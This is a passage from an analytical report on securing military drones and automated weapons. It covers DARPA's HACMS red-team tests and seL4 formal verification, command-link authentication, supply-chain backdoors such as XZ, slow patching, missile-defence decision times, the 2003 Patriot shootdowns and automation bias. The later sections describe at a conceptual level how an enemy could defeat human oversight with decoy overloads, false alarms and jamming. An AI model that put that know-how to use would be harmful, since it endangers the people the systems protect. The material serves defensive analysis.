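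Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, assumed an attacker who knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. They focused on remote attacks because one attacker could use them against many vehicles at once. To limit the scope, they also assumed the hardware worked correctly.

The two aircraft were a commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself but has room for two pilots. Before the researchers changed anything, a professional red team had six weeks of unrestricted access to the vehicles and to their documents and source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The red team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then fly the quadcopter themselves. In 2013 they compromised the Little Bird so thoroughly that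 they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by developers of the operating system kernel that HACMS used. DARPA's *HACMS* recounts that Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to cyberattack.

### The rebuild and the later attacks

HACMS ran in three 18-month phases. In the first, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software was *memory safe*, which rules out attacks that overwrite neighbouring memory, and that the quadcopter would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message. They also proved that every valid message that arrived would eventually reach the motor controller, because software that ignored all messages would be safe from malicious ones but useless.

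The red team had another six weeks, again with all the code and documents, and could not break in by radio. A DARPA expert said the quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". But the original quadcopter had no security, so the before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the proofs rather than from adding authentication.

The second phase produced better evidence. The researchers gave the quadcopter separate mission and flight computers, like the Little Bird's, and deliberately included unverified software. They divided the mission computer into isolated *partitions*, with an ordinary Linux operating system and a camera application in one and the critical software in another. They gave the red team full administrator rights inside the camera partition. In six weeks, the red team could neither break into the vehicles from outside nor get out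 of the partition. When it attacked from inside the partition during a flight, it destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter's flight controls kept working.

In the third phase the researchers added *geofencing*, a program that overrides the others if the aircraft is about to leave a set area. In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a course around hills near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not make the flight unsafe. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions one safety pilot, who did not touch the controls. DARPA reports two test pilots on board and at the controls, perhaps because it describes a different flight.

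Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that DARPA later let hackers at the DEF CON conference try to take over the quadcopter, and that none succeeded. DARPA says nobody has hacked the system yet. However, the tests excluded jamming, hardware attacks and, in the early phases, physical access, and a state might spend years on an attack instead of six weeks. The case for HACMS therefore depends on the proofs as well as the red team's failures.

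Losing the camera application did not endanger the quadcopter, but it would end a reconnaissance drone's mission. A drone that navigates by camera might also lose track of its position.

### What the proof of seL4 establishes

The partitions held because of seL4, a *microkernel*. A kernel is the core of an operating system and decides which programs may use which memory and devices. A microkernel contains only the functions that need full privileges. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, few enough for mathematicians and engineers to verify completely. At the lowest error rates that Scharre cites for rigorously tested software, 10,000 lines would still contain one to five errors, and one error in a kernel can undo the isolation of every program running on it.

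The central proof compares the kernel with an abstract specification of what it should do:

$$\text{behaviours of the compiled kernel} \subseteq \text{behaviours of the C code} \subseteq \text{behaviours in the specification}$$

Programmers write the kernel's C code, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor. If the C code matches the kernel's specification and the compiled instructions match the C code, the running kernel never does anything the specification excludes, whatever the input. Heiser (2020) pointed out that verifying the compiled version also means engineers need not trust the compiler.

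Further proofs show that the specification itself provides useful security. One of them concerns integrity. Let $s$ be the state of the system before a program $c$ acts, $s'$ the state afterwards, and $W(c)$ everything that the owners' access policy allows $c$ to change. For every object $o$ in the system,

$$o \notin W(c) \;\Rightarrow\; s'(o) = s(o)$$

An object outside $W(c)$ therefore stays unchanged, whatever code $c$ runs. In the reconnaissance drone, the policy might let the camera software write to its own memory and send messages to the mission manager, the program that plans the route. An intruder in the camera software can corrupt the pictures and send false messages, but cannot overwrite the route or send orders to the flight computer. A related proof shows that no program can acquire more authority than the policy gives it, so the intruder cannot grant himself new rights either.

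A similar result holds for confidentiality, so the camera software cannot read the drone's secret keys unless the policy allows it. In the HACMS design, a single program held the keys and was the only route from the radio to the flight computer. The designers could therefore concentrate on getting that program right and assume that the camera software, the wireless link and their drivers were already compromised.

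### What the proof assumes

The guarantee from seL4's proof depends on conditions outside the kernel. The processor must behave as its mathematical model describes, so a hidden function in the chip could break the guarantee. The program that checks the proof must be correct. The owners must also write the right access policy, because seL4 will let the camera software write to the flight computer if the policy permits it.

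The confidentiality proof also does not cover *timing channels*. A program can sometimes pass information to another program, or learn about it, through small differences in how long shared operations take. Researchers at UNSW Sydney were still working on a proof of protection against this in 2026, according to the seL4 Summit (2026). Leaking a drone's key this way is more serious than leaking a few words of text, because whoever has the key can give the drone orders.

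The compiler CompCert is an example of how an assumption can fail. Its developers had proved that it translates programs correctly, but researchers who tested it with random programs still found errors. Fisher and colleagues explain that the errors were in a part the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. The developers fixed and verified the uncovered part. The researchers who had tested CompCert used about six years of processor time to look for errors in the verified part and found none, although they found errors in every other compiler they tested.

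These proofs also do not show that a learned component gives the right answers. seL4 can stop an intruder from altering an image classifier, but the classifier may still mistake a decoy for a tank. The U.S. Army says DARPA is still exploring how to secure large neural networks.

The isolation also does not stop a compromised program from sending false data. On the Little Bird, an intruder in the camera partition could still send such data to the mission manager, which checked what it received. But a false position that drifts slowly might pass such a check, as it can pass the residual test for satellite readings.

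Even the HACMS aircraft had no formal proof that the whole vehicle was secure. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the step from the kernel's theorems to the security of the complete system was informal. Engineers examined the design to argue that the system was secure, much as they would for any other aircraft, but they were far more certain about the kernel it was built on.

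### What has followed HACMS by 2026

The main obstacle to wider use has been effort. Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more. Heiser, one of its developers, put the cost at about $400 per line. At that rate, the F-35's 20 million lines of software would cost $8 billion. Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever verify all software this thoroughly. They recommend verifying only the parts that the rest depends on.

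DARPA's successor programme, PROVERS, is meant to let ordinary engineers do this work. *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems* describes a 42-month programme in three phases, with its own red team. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, September 2025) reports an early result from the contractor Collins Aerospace, whose software for coordinating several drones ran unmodified on seL4 and completed a surveillance mission.

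The mission was a simulation that included one real onboard computer. That computer's software ran inside a single *virtual machine*, a program that imitates a whole computer, and two applications that did not fit ran elsewhere in the simulator. Cofer counts the small number of outside connections as a security benefit. The kernel's developers are more cautious. They write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that moving an existing system into a virtual machine adds no security by itself. The benefit comes when engineers divide the system so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the others. Collins had made a useful start but had not yet repeated what HACMS achieved in flight.

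By 2026, engineers at the company Galois had verified an existing network driver for a deployed system, using a tool that had improved considerably during PROVERS, according to the seL4 Summit programme. They had to replace the driver's calls to the kernel with simplified stand-ins. Another team was building a version of the Army's robotics software for ground vehicles on seL4 and had reached the proof-of-concept stage.

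Engineers have also begun to use language models for the most laborious steps. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) had a model turn English requirements into formal ones, write the code and repair it until a verification tool accepted the result. At first the model ran for more than half an hour without completing one block of formal requirements. After the researchers gave it reusable rules drawn from a worked example, it produced more than 40 formal requirements, and the finished application passed verification.

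The example was an incubator for newborn babies from a US aviation handbook, so it is not evidence about weapons. Verification can catch code that does not match the formal requirements, but if the model mistranslates the English into a formal requirement, it can then generate code that meets the wrong requirement and passes verification.

Work on equipment in service has gone further in a few cases. The Army reports that in a 2024 test on the MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, a red team hacked the system but could not make the vehicle do anything its operator had not approved. DARPA is also applying its tools to the MQ-9 Reaper in a project announced in June 2025. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* gives each such project about 24 months, so the Reaper project would end in mid-2027.

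Shull (2026), a Pentagon software official, counted more than 20 cases in *Provable Security* in which DARPA's tools had moved into military acquisition programmes. Yet the Pentagon's strategy for wider use, which a Senate committee had ordered, was still a draft in May 2026. Shull listed as obstacles a shortage of experts, the difficulty of fitting proofs into normal development, a belief that they cost too much, and the lack of policies that reward their use. According to the Army, DARPA estimates that applying the tools broadly could eliminate 80 to 90 per cent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. This is the developer's own estimate, and it is hard to see how anyone could check it before the current projects report.

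### Protecting the command link

A command link needs both encryption and authentication, because one does not guarantee the other. Encryption prevents an enemy from reading a message, while authentication lets the drone check that the message came from someone who holds the right key.

In December 2009 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had used software that cost about $26 to intercept live video from American drones. They could do this because the video was unencrypted. There was no sign that they had taken control of a drone, so this was a breach of confidentiality only. In the terms of the working definition, officials had chosen the wrong stated adversary. The newspaper reported that they had known of the weakness since the 1990s but had assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit it.

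To authenticate an order, the operator's computer combines the message $m$, a counter $n$ and a secret key $k$ to calculate a short code, or tag:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(n, m)$$

The drone has the same key and repeats the calculation. If an enemy changes the message, the tags no longer match and the drone drops it. The counter goes up with every message, so the drone can also reject a recording of an old order. An enemy without the key can only guess the tag. Each guess at a 32-bit tag has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right, so at 100 guesses a second, a correct guess would take well over a year on average. A longer tag makes guessing hopeless but takes up more space in every message.

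Attackers therefore look for ways around the cryptography, and may steal the key from a ground station or a captured drone. Small machines are especially exposed. At the seL4 Summit, the developers of a protected version of the Throwbot, a reconnaissance robot that a soldier can throw, described it as easy to carry off and take apart. If every drone has its own key, capturing one does not give the enemy control of the others. However, the army then has more keys to distribute, and drones that communicate with each other need some way to authenticate nearby drones.

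Authentication also does not show that an order is sensible. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the HACMS autopilot was protected against malformed messages, but a well-formed message could still do harm if the protocol allowed it. Geofencing limits the damage because it applies to every order, including one from an enemy with stolen credentials, but it does not stop a harmful order to fly somewhere inside the fence.

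None of these measures prevents jamming. The HACMS proof that valid messages reach the motor controller applies only to messages that the vehicle receives. Encryption also does not hide the transmission, so an enemy who cannot read a signal may still be able to locate its source.

### Suppliers and software updates

A supplier can introduce malicious code before a drone sends or receives any messages. Fisher (2025) uses the example of XZ, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years, became one of its maintainers and added a hidden entry point. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. A military drone that runs Linux could contain code from hundreds of such projects, most of them not written by its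 manufacturer.

Manufacturers guard against tampering after release by using a private key to add a *digital signature* to each program. The drone uses the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the program. In a *secure start-up*, the processor first runs a small program that nobody can change, which checks the signature on the next program before running it. Each program then checks the next in the same way until the whole system is running. The drone should also refuse old versions, because an enemy could otherwise install one with a valid signature and a known flaw.

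A signature shows who released a program but not whether that person is honest. Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer, so the malicious versions of XZ came with valid signatures. Secure start-up does little against an attack that changes a program in memory after the drone has started, though restarting may remove the intruder. Both measures stop a maintenance worker or a thief from quietly replacing the software, but the drone's components also need to be isolated from one another. In the last HACMS demonstration, a camera with malware already installed could not make the Little Bird leave its permitted area.

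Isolation works less well against a malicious chip. A compromised radio chip can block or alter messages, but it cannot read them or forge a valid order if the drone encrypts and authenticates them outside that chip. A compromised main processor is much worse, because it runs the kernel that is supposed to isolate everything else. The kernel's isolation assumes that the processor works correctly, which is a reason to care more about who makes the processor than about who makes most other parts.

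Rules about country of origin are a rough substitute for this kind of analysis. In 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for several weeks because a magnet in each aircraft contained a Chinese alloy, although officials said it posed no security risk. The ban on such alloys protected the supply of materials more than the aircraft's software. A rule about foreign hardware would not have caught the backdoor in XZ, which was open-source code that anyone could inspect.

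### Why fielded weapons get repairs slowly

Fixing a software flaw takes longer in a weapon than in a phone because even a small change may affect the timing of the weapon's flight controls or the way it works with other equipment. A phone manufacturer can often send out a fix within days. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) says that development and cyber testing can take 12 to 18 months in a typical software upgrade for an older weapon. The owners then have to get the fix to every machine, including those at sea or in a front-line depot, and the fleet runs two versions until they finish.

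The Army adds that an unverified update may break a system when the unit using it has no communications and cannot get help. For some older equipment, nobody has the source code any more, so engineers must repair the compiled program directly. DARPA's Assured Micropatching tools are for this.

A commander can get a repair sooner by skipping the tests, but the untested repair may ground or crash his own aircraft, and an enemy who learned that the army installs untested updates would have a good reason to attack the updates. Isolating software components from each other is a better compromise. If engineers can show that the camera software cannot affect the flight controls, they can reasonably repair the camera software without retesting the flight controls. At the seL4 Summit, a speaker from the engineering company ABB described this approach for industrial control systems, where updates must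 not disturb certified safety functions.

Formal methods may also reduce the number of repairs a weapon needs. They can move some of the checking to when programmers write the code, and DARPA hopes to show on the Reaper that this also shortens testing. It has not yet published results that would settle the question.

### Faster discovery and repair with AI

Finding software flaws has become much faster. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest for systems that use AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Team Atlanta won the final in August 2025, as DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported. In the final, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. A repair took 45 minutes on average.

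The same change appears to be happening outside the contest. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports an open-source programming language, told the seL4 Summit that AI analysis of code had gone from an annoyance in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. This is one organiser's impression, but it draws on the experience of his volunteers, who have to deal with the reports.

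The contest used open-source programs, not weapon software. An AI system can read, run and test such programs repeatedly on ordinary computers. The software in a weapon is usually secret, may run only on unusual hardware, and may control motors that a tester cannot safely switch on thousands of times. Attackers who lack the source code would need to steal it or work from a captured machine. Still, weapons increasingly contain open-source components, and a flaw in one of these may also make the weapon vulnerable.

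Attackers and defenders can both use the new tools, and the contest's systems are openly available, but weapons are slow to repair, which favours the attacker. Suppose engineers need one month to write a repair and 15 months to test it. If AI reduces the writing to an hour, the owners still wait about 15 months instead of 16. An attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit it without first testing the attack against every aircraft standard.

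A weapon's owners have the advantage over attackers before it enters service. They have the source code, which the attacker may not, and they can fix a flaw found during development by editing the code, without having to retest the whole fleet.

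## Speed of reaction against human control

A crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. Letting a weapon fire automatically saves the time a human decision would take, but it also lets an enemy trigger the weapon with a convincing false alarm. Repairing a flaw in a weapon can take more than a year.

### A time budget for missile defence

A missile flying at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, covers 10 kilometres in 14.7 seconds. If a ship's radar first picks it up at that distance, the defenders have to detect it, identify it, decide what to do and intercept it within that time. The time left for the decision is

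$$t_{\text{decision}} = \frac{D - d}{v} - \frac{d}{u} - t_{\text{detect}} - t_{\text{identify}}$$

Here $D$ is the distance at detection, $v$ is the missile's speed, $d$ is the shortest distance at which the defenders can safely destroy it, and $u$ is the interceptor's average speed. Suppose $d$ is 2 kilometres, because debris from a closer interception might hit the ship, and $u$ is 500 metres per second. With two seconds for detection and three for identification, which are also invented figures, the budget looks like this:

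| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Detection: confirming that the radar echo is a real object | 2.0 |
| Identification: working out what it is and whose it is | 3.0 |
| Decision | 2.8 |
| Interception: the interceptor's flight, plus the missile's last 2 kilometres | 6.9 |

In 2.8 seconds, a person already watching the right screen could press a button but could hardly check whether the identification was correct.

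The time left for a decision depends heavily on the distance at detection. If an aircraft's radar finds the same missile at 20 kilometres, the defenders gain another 14.7 seconds, which gives them 17.5 seconds to decide. Better sensors can therefore give people enough time to keep control. A missile twice as fast, detected at 10 kilometres, leaves minus three seconds, so even a computer that decided instantly would be too late unless the other steps became shorter. A propeller-driven drone at 50 metres per second leaves about two and a half minutes. A rule that treats all threats alike will be wrong about many of them, because people can decide quickly enough for only some.

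A defense can react only after something detects the attack. On March 1, 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to an Army report described in Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded. Faster decisions by people or machines would therefore not have helped.

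### When to act without waiting

Once an alarm has sounded, waiting for a person is costly if the attack is real and the person responds too late. Acting at once is costly if the alarm is false and a person would have noticed. The following rule compares the two costs. It is an illustration, not the doctrine of any armed force. The owners should let the machine act automatically if

$$p\,f\,L > (1-p)\,e\,C$$

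where

- $p$ is the chance that an alarm is real
- $f$ is the share of real attacks for which a human would be too late
- $L$ is the loss from a late response
- $e$ is the share of false alarms that a human would catch
- $C$ is the cost of a wrong action, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft.

Suppose $f$ is 0.6, $L$ is 100, $e$ is 0.8 and $C$ is 200. If 90 per cent of alarms are real, the left side is 54 and the right side is 16, so the machine should act. If the enemy feeds it false alarms until only 20 per cent are real, the left side falls to 12 and the right side rises to 128, so the same weapon, with the same crew and time budget, should wait.

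The two sides are equal when

$$p = \frac{eC}{fL + eC} = \frac{160}{220} \approx 0.73$$

An enemy can push the share of real alarms below this figure with only a few false ones. If nine alarms in ten were real, three more false ones would reduce the share to nine in 13, or 0.69. The owners therefore need to know how easily an enemy can cause a false alarm, which may change during a war.

The values of $f$ and $e$ are not fixed either. A tired operator with 40 alarms on the screen will be late more often and catch fewer mistakes. If the operator approves everything, $e$ is zero, and waiting for approval delays the response without preventing any errors.

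### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some of the best-documented failures of an automated defence involved Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is an American ground-based system whose radar and control station direct missiles against aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

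In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with air defence, much of it as an Army psychologist. He reports that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many other objects in the air and classification errors are more likely. The Army at first advised against using the automatic mode. That guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the Army used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles and came to trust it more than Hawley thought the evidence justified.

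On March 22, 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which automatically answers a coded radio signal, and got no reply.

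The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A second, unencrypted form of IFF might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had less information about the surrounding air traffic.

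These were ordinary wartime problems, and the system's design gave the crew little protection from them. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered many models from around the world, but the inquiry thought they should have been based on what Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. An American investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The process therefore included a human decision, but the procedures led the crew to the same conclusion as the computer.

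After this incident, commanders wanted a chance to check a target before Patriot fired. Hawley writes that they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

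The official account differs slightly from Hawley's. Central Command's summary, as reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, said that two batteries had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but gave no further detail. According to Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, the command released its findings only after more than 20 months. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers that hindsight and blames the design of the safeguard, which he says turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. In his version, nobody knowingly approved the second launch, which complicates the usual description of the 2003 shootdowns as mistakes made with a human in the loop.

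The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed the whole campaign and called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot was operating among few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

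If a system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms in 41,000 sorties, compared with nine alarms for real missiles. That would make $p$ about 0.69, which is below the threshold in the example above. Automatic fire can therefore be a bad choice even with a very low error rate per aircraft, if there are enough aircraft.

The board recommended more operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and repairs to the encrypted IFF, which had also performed poorly in exercises. In the meantime, the Air Force, which had operational control over the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, but Hawley says the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because such a missile often arrives before anyone could get permission.

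### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Hawley considers unwarranted trust a major cause of the Patriot incidents. He also doubts that people can reliably supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, because they have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and then understand a situation at once. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

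Automation bias seems to vary with a person's experience of AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. If this carries over to weapons, a short introductory course could make operators more likely to trust AI advice too much.

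*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports what it describes as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The military group was better calibrated in its views of AI and less prone to the bias. This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply follow a computer's recommendations, but weaker evidence about a Patriot crew in its third week of a war, since an experiment can hardly reproduce the boredom or the fear of being hit.

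The Patriot cases may not contradict the West Point result, because the paper also warns about procedures that instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The error then comes from the organisation rather than the operator's psychology. The Tornado inquiry found something similar. Better-calibrated operators would help little if they were still instructed to engage early and trust the system.

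Hawley adds that the Army changed its training after 2003, teaching crews to question the computer's classifications and having them practise situations like those in Iraq. But the courses did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. As of 2017, similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

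### Mistakes that people make without much help

Removing automation doesn't eliminate this kind of accident. On the night of December 21, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other passed a plane-length or two behind its target. The Navy investigation described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) found that members of the ship's crew had tagged the jets as "unknown" because they thought all friendly aircraft had landed. IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, but the ship's crew believed both were working.

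In the Gettysburg case, the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after somebody said on the radio, "Stop shooting at us." This suggests that the earlier estimate of harm from a subverted drone was not too pessimistic in assuming that its operator would need five minutes to stop it.

A person can also repeat a mistake quickly. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks on Kuwait in March 2026. All six crew members survived. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* account, based on unnamed sources, in which a single Kuwaiti pilot launched a missile at each of the three. If the account is right, it counts against Scharre's argument that a person will notice a failure after the first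 wrong shot. A person can limit the damage only if he learns of the mistake before his next decision, and this pilot presumably had no reason to think that his first shot was wrong.

### The flash crash and unintended escalation

So far, each example has involved one side's weapons. When automated systems on both sides react to each other, they can produce a result neither owner wanted, even if each system works as designed. The usual evidence for this comes from finance.

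On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1,000 points, roughly 9 per cent, and recovered much of the loss within about 20 minutes. In a joint report that September, the two US agencies that regulate securities and futures trading found that a fund had started an automatic programme to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The programme set its pace by the volume of trading in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and passed them quickly back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the fund's programme sold faster. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

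A British trader may also have contributed to the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged him with manipulating the market by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. How much he affected the crash is still disputed, but his method resembles feeding false alarms to a weapon, because other traders' programmes responded to orders he never meant to execute.

Two automated defences could form a similar loop. If each responds to the other's last action with one that is 20 per cent stronger, the level of force is about six times higher after ten responses ($1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$). Leaders would have over a week to notice and telephone each other if there were one response a day, but only ten seconds if there were one a second.

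The analogy has serious limits. Exchanges can pause trading for everyone at once, but no comparable body can pause two armies. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most absurd trades of May 6, whereas the damage from a missile strike can't be undone. An exchange of fire is also usually slower than a trading loop, because missiles take time to fly and launchers run out of ammunition. The comparison fits automatic cyber defences better, because they can block, probe or retaliate at computer speed. The crash is evidence that fast automated systems can amplify each other's actions, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a war between machines is.

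It also provides evidence for both sides of the argument about human control. People could not have reviewed each trade in time, and the measure that worked was automatic. But that measure worked by stopping the machines long enough to break the feedback loop.

### The argument that human approval cannot keep pace

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues for machine speed but does not call for autonomy everywhere. It argues that AI can cut the time needed to observe and interpret a situation to almost nothing, but that the whole cycle still runs at human speed if a person makes the decision. According to the article, an opponent who removes the person will be faster by orders of magnitude.

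The article starts with cyber defence, citing the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. If attackers need only minutes, a defence that sends each proposed repair to a person for review may lose every time.

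The more damaging part of the argument is that the reviewer can't verify the machine's reasoning. A person approving a list of targets drawn from intercepted signals, images and movement data cannot repeat the analysis, though he can reject obvious mistakes, which the article accepts is valuable. The article cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that Israeli operators in Gaza, under pressure to strike quickly, relied on lists from a system called Lavender that they could not meaningfully check. It also cites a Microsoft arrangement in which American "escorts" entered code changes for more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding the changes. When approval becomes a formality, it still delays the system but gives its owners no protection. In the rule above, $f$ is high and $e$ is close to zero.

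Missile defence supports the argument too. Hawley criticises Patriot, but he thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles clearly requires a high level of automation, because operators who tried to approve or closely supervise every shot could be overwhelmed. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a British blog post, calls human oversight necessary for now but warns that it may not scale to systems that assess, decide and act by themselves.

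The cyber figures are less decisive for weapons, because an hour of human review is a tiny part of the time it takes to repair one. They matter more for measures that take effect immediately, such as cutting off a suspicious connection, which are also easier to reverse. With the earlier values and $p$ at 0.2, automatic action was a bad choice because a wrong action meant a loss of 200. If the loss is only 10, because the owners can restore a blocked connection within minutes, the comparison is 12 against 6.4 and the machine should act. The Cipher Brief article also recommends different rules for reversible and irreversible actions. It describes autonomous lethal force as the harder case and acknowledges that most of the capabilities under discussion lack the evidence needed for trust.

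### The argument that speed is overvalued

Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that armed forces have turned a sensible tactical idea into an unquestioned doctrine. The idea came from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who held that the side that observes, orients, decides and acts faster will win. This made sense for pilots, who were independent of each other and whose loyalty was hardly in doubt. The article points out that Boyd's cycle includes no check on whether the decision-maker is trustworthy, so a faster cycle only helps the enemy if the enemy has corrupted the machine that decides.

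The article also warns that one cyberattack could reach a whole fleet, whereas the occasional attacks by Afghan soldiers on the American troops beside them remained local. Keeping people in control therefore reduces the attack surface and makes it more likely that somebody will notice when equipment behaves oddly. The article recommends that the military keep older stand-alone equipment and train people to navigate, communicate and fight without networks.

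False alarms make the argument stronger. A machine that fires on a fixed signal gives the enemy some control over when and where it fires. In the Patriot cases, a faulty transponder and radar interference were enough to cause a launch without any enemy involvement, and an enemy could try to imitate both. Requiring confirmation from a person with other sources of information makes such deception much harder. The delay also matters less than advocates of speed tend to imply when the threat is slow or far away, as with the drone that leaves two and a half minutes.

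The article overstates its case when it calls human thinking the ultimate "unhackable code", because people were being deceived long before computers existed. Human error can also spread, since operators share training, procedures and screens, and one false track on a network may reach them all. The article does not measure how often people catch a compromised machine. It does concede that where speed is critical, armed forces must accept highly automated systems and their cyber risk.

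Both sides accept automation against fast attacks, and neither wants machines to make every lethal decision. They disagree about how many decisions are urgent and whether a human reviewer adds anything. Owners can use the time budget to answer much of the first question for a particular threat. Answering the second requires an estimate of $e$, which owners could get by inserting unannounced false alarms into exercises and counting how many the crews catch.

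### Attacks on the human

An enemy who knows that a person must approve each shot can attack that person's ability to decide, most simply by overloading them with alarms. An operator who needs 10 seconds for each alarm can deal with six a minute. If decoys raise the rate to 12 a minute, the queue grows by six every minute. After five minutes, 30 alarms are waiting, and a new one will wait another five minutes. The enemy can then send the real missile. More operators would help, as would software that sorts alarms by urgency, but the enemy can try to mislead the software too.

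The enemy can also deceive the operator by corrupting what appears on the screen. The operator may know only what the machine's sensors and software show him, so a false track that deceives the machine may well deceive him too. A person adds protection mainly when he has a separate source of information, such as a flight schedule, another unit's radar or a telephone line to the air base. The Tornado battery had little such information, and the inquiry thought that a wider view of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

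An enemy can cut the link between a weapon and a remote operator, so the weapon's owners have to decide beforehand what it does when the operator can't respond. If it holds fire, the enemy can disarm it by jamming the link, but if it fires on its own, jamming lets the enemy choose when a weapon that needs human approval becomes autonomous. Holding fire is usually better for an attacking weapon, which can return and try again, but if a ship's defensive gun holds fire, the ship might be lost.

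An enemy may also want the crew to stop trusting a system that works. Repeated false alarms could persuade commanders to switch a defence to standby or withdraw its authority to fire. The Air Force did this after the second Patriot shootdown, for good reasons and without any enemy prompting. A state that provoked one such accident could gain more from the resulting restrictions than from the loss of an aircraft.

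### Approval, veto and authority delegated in advance

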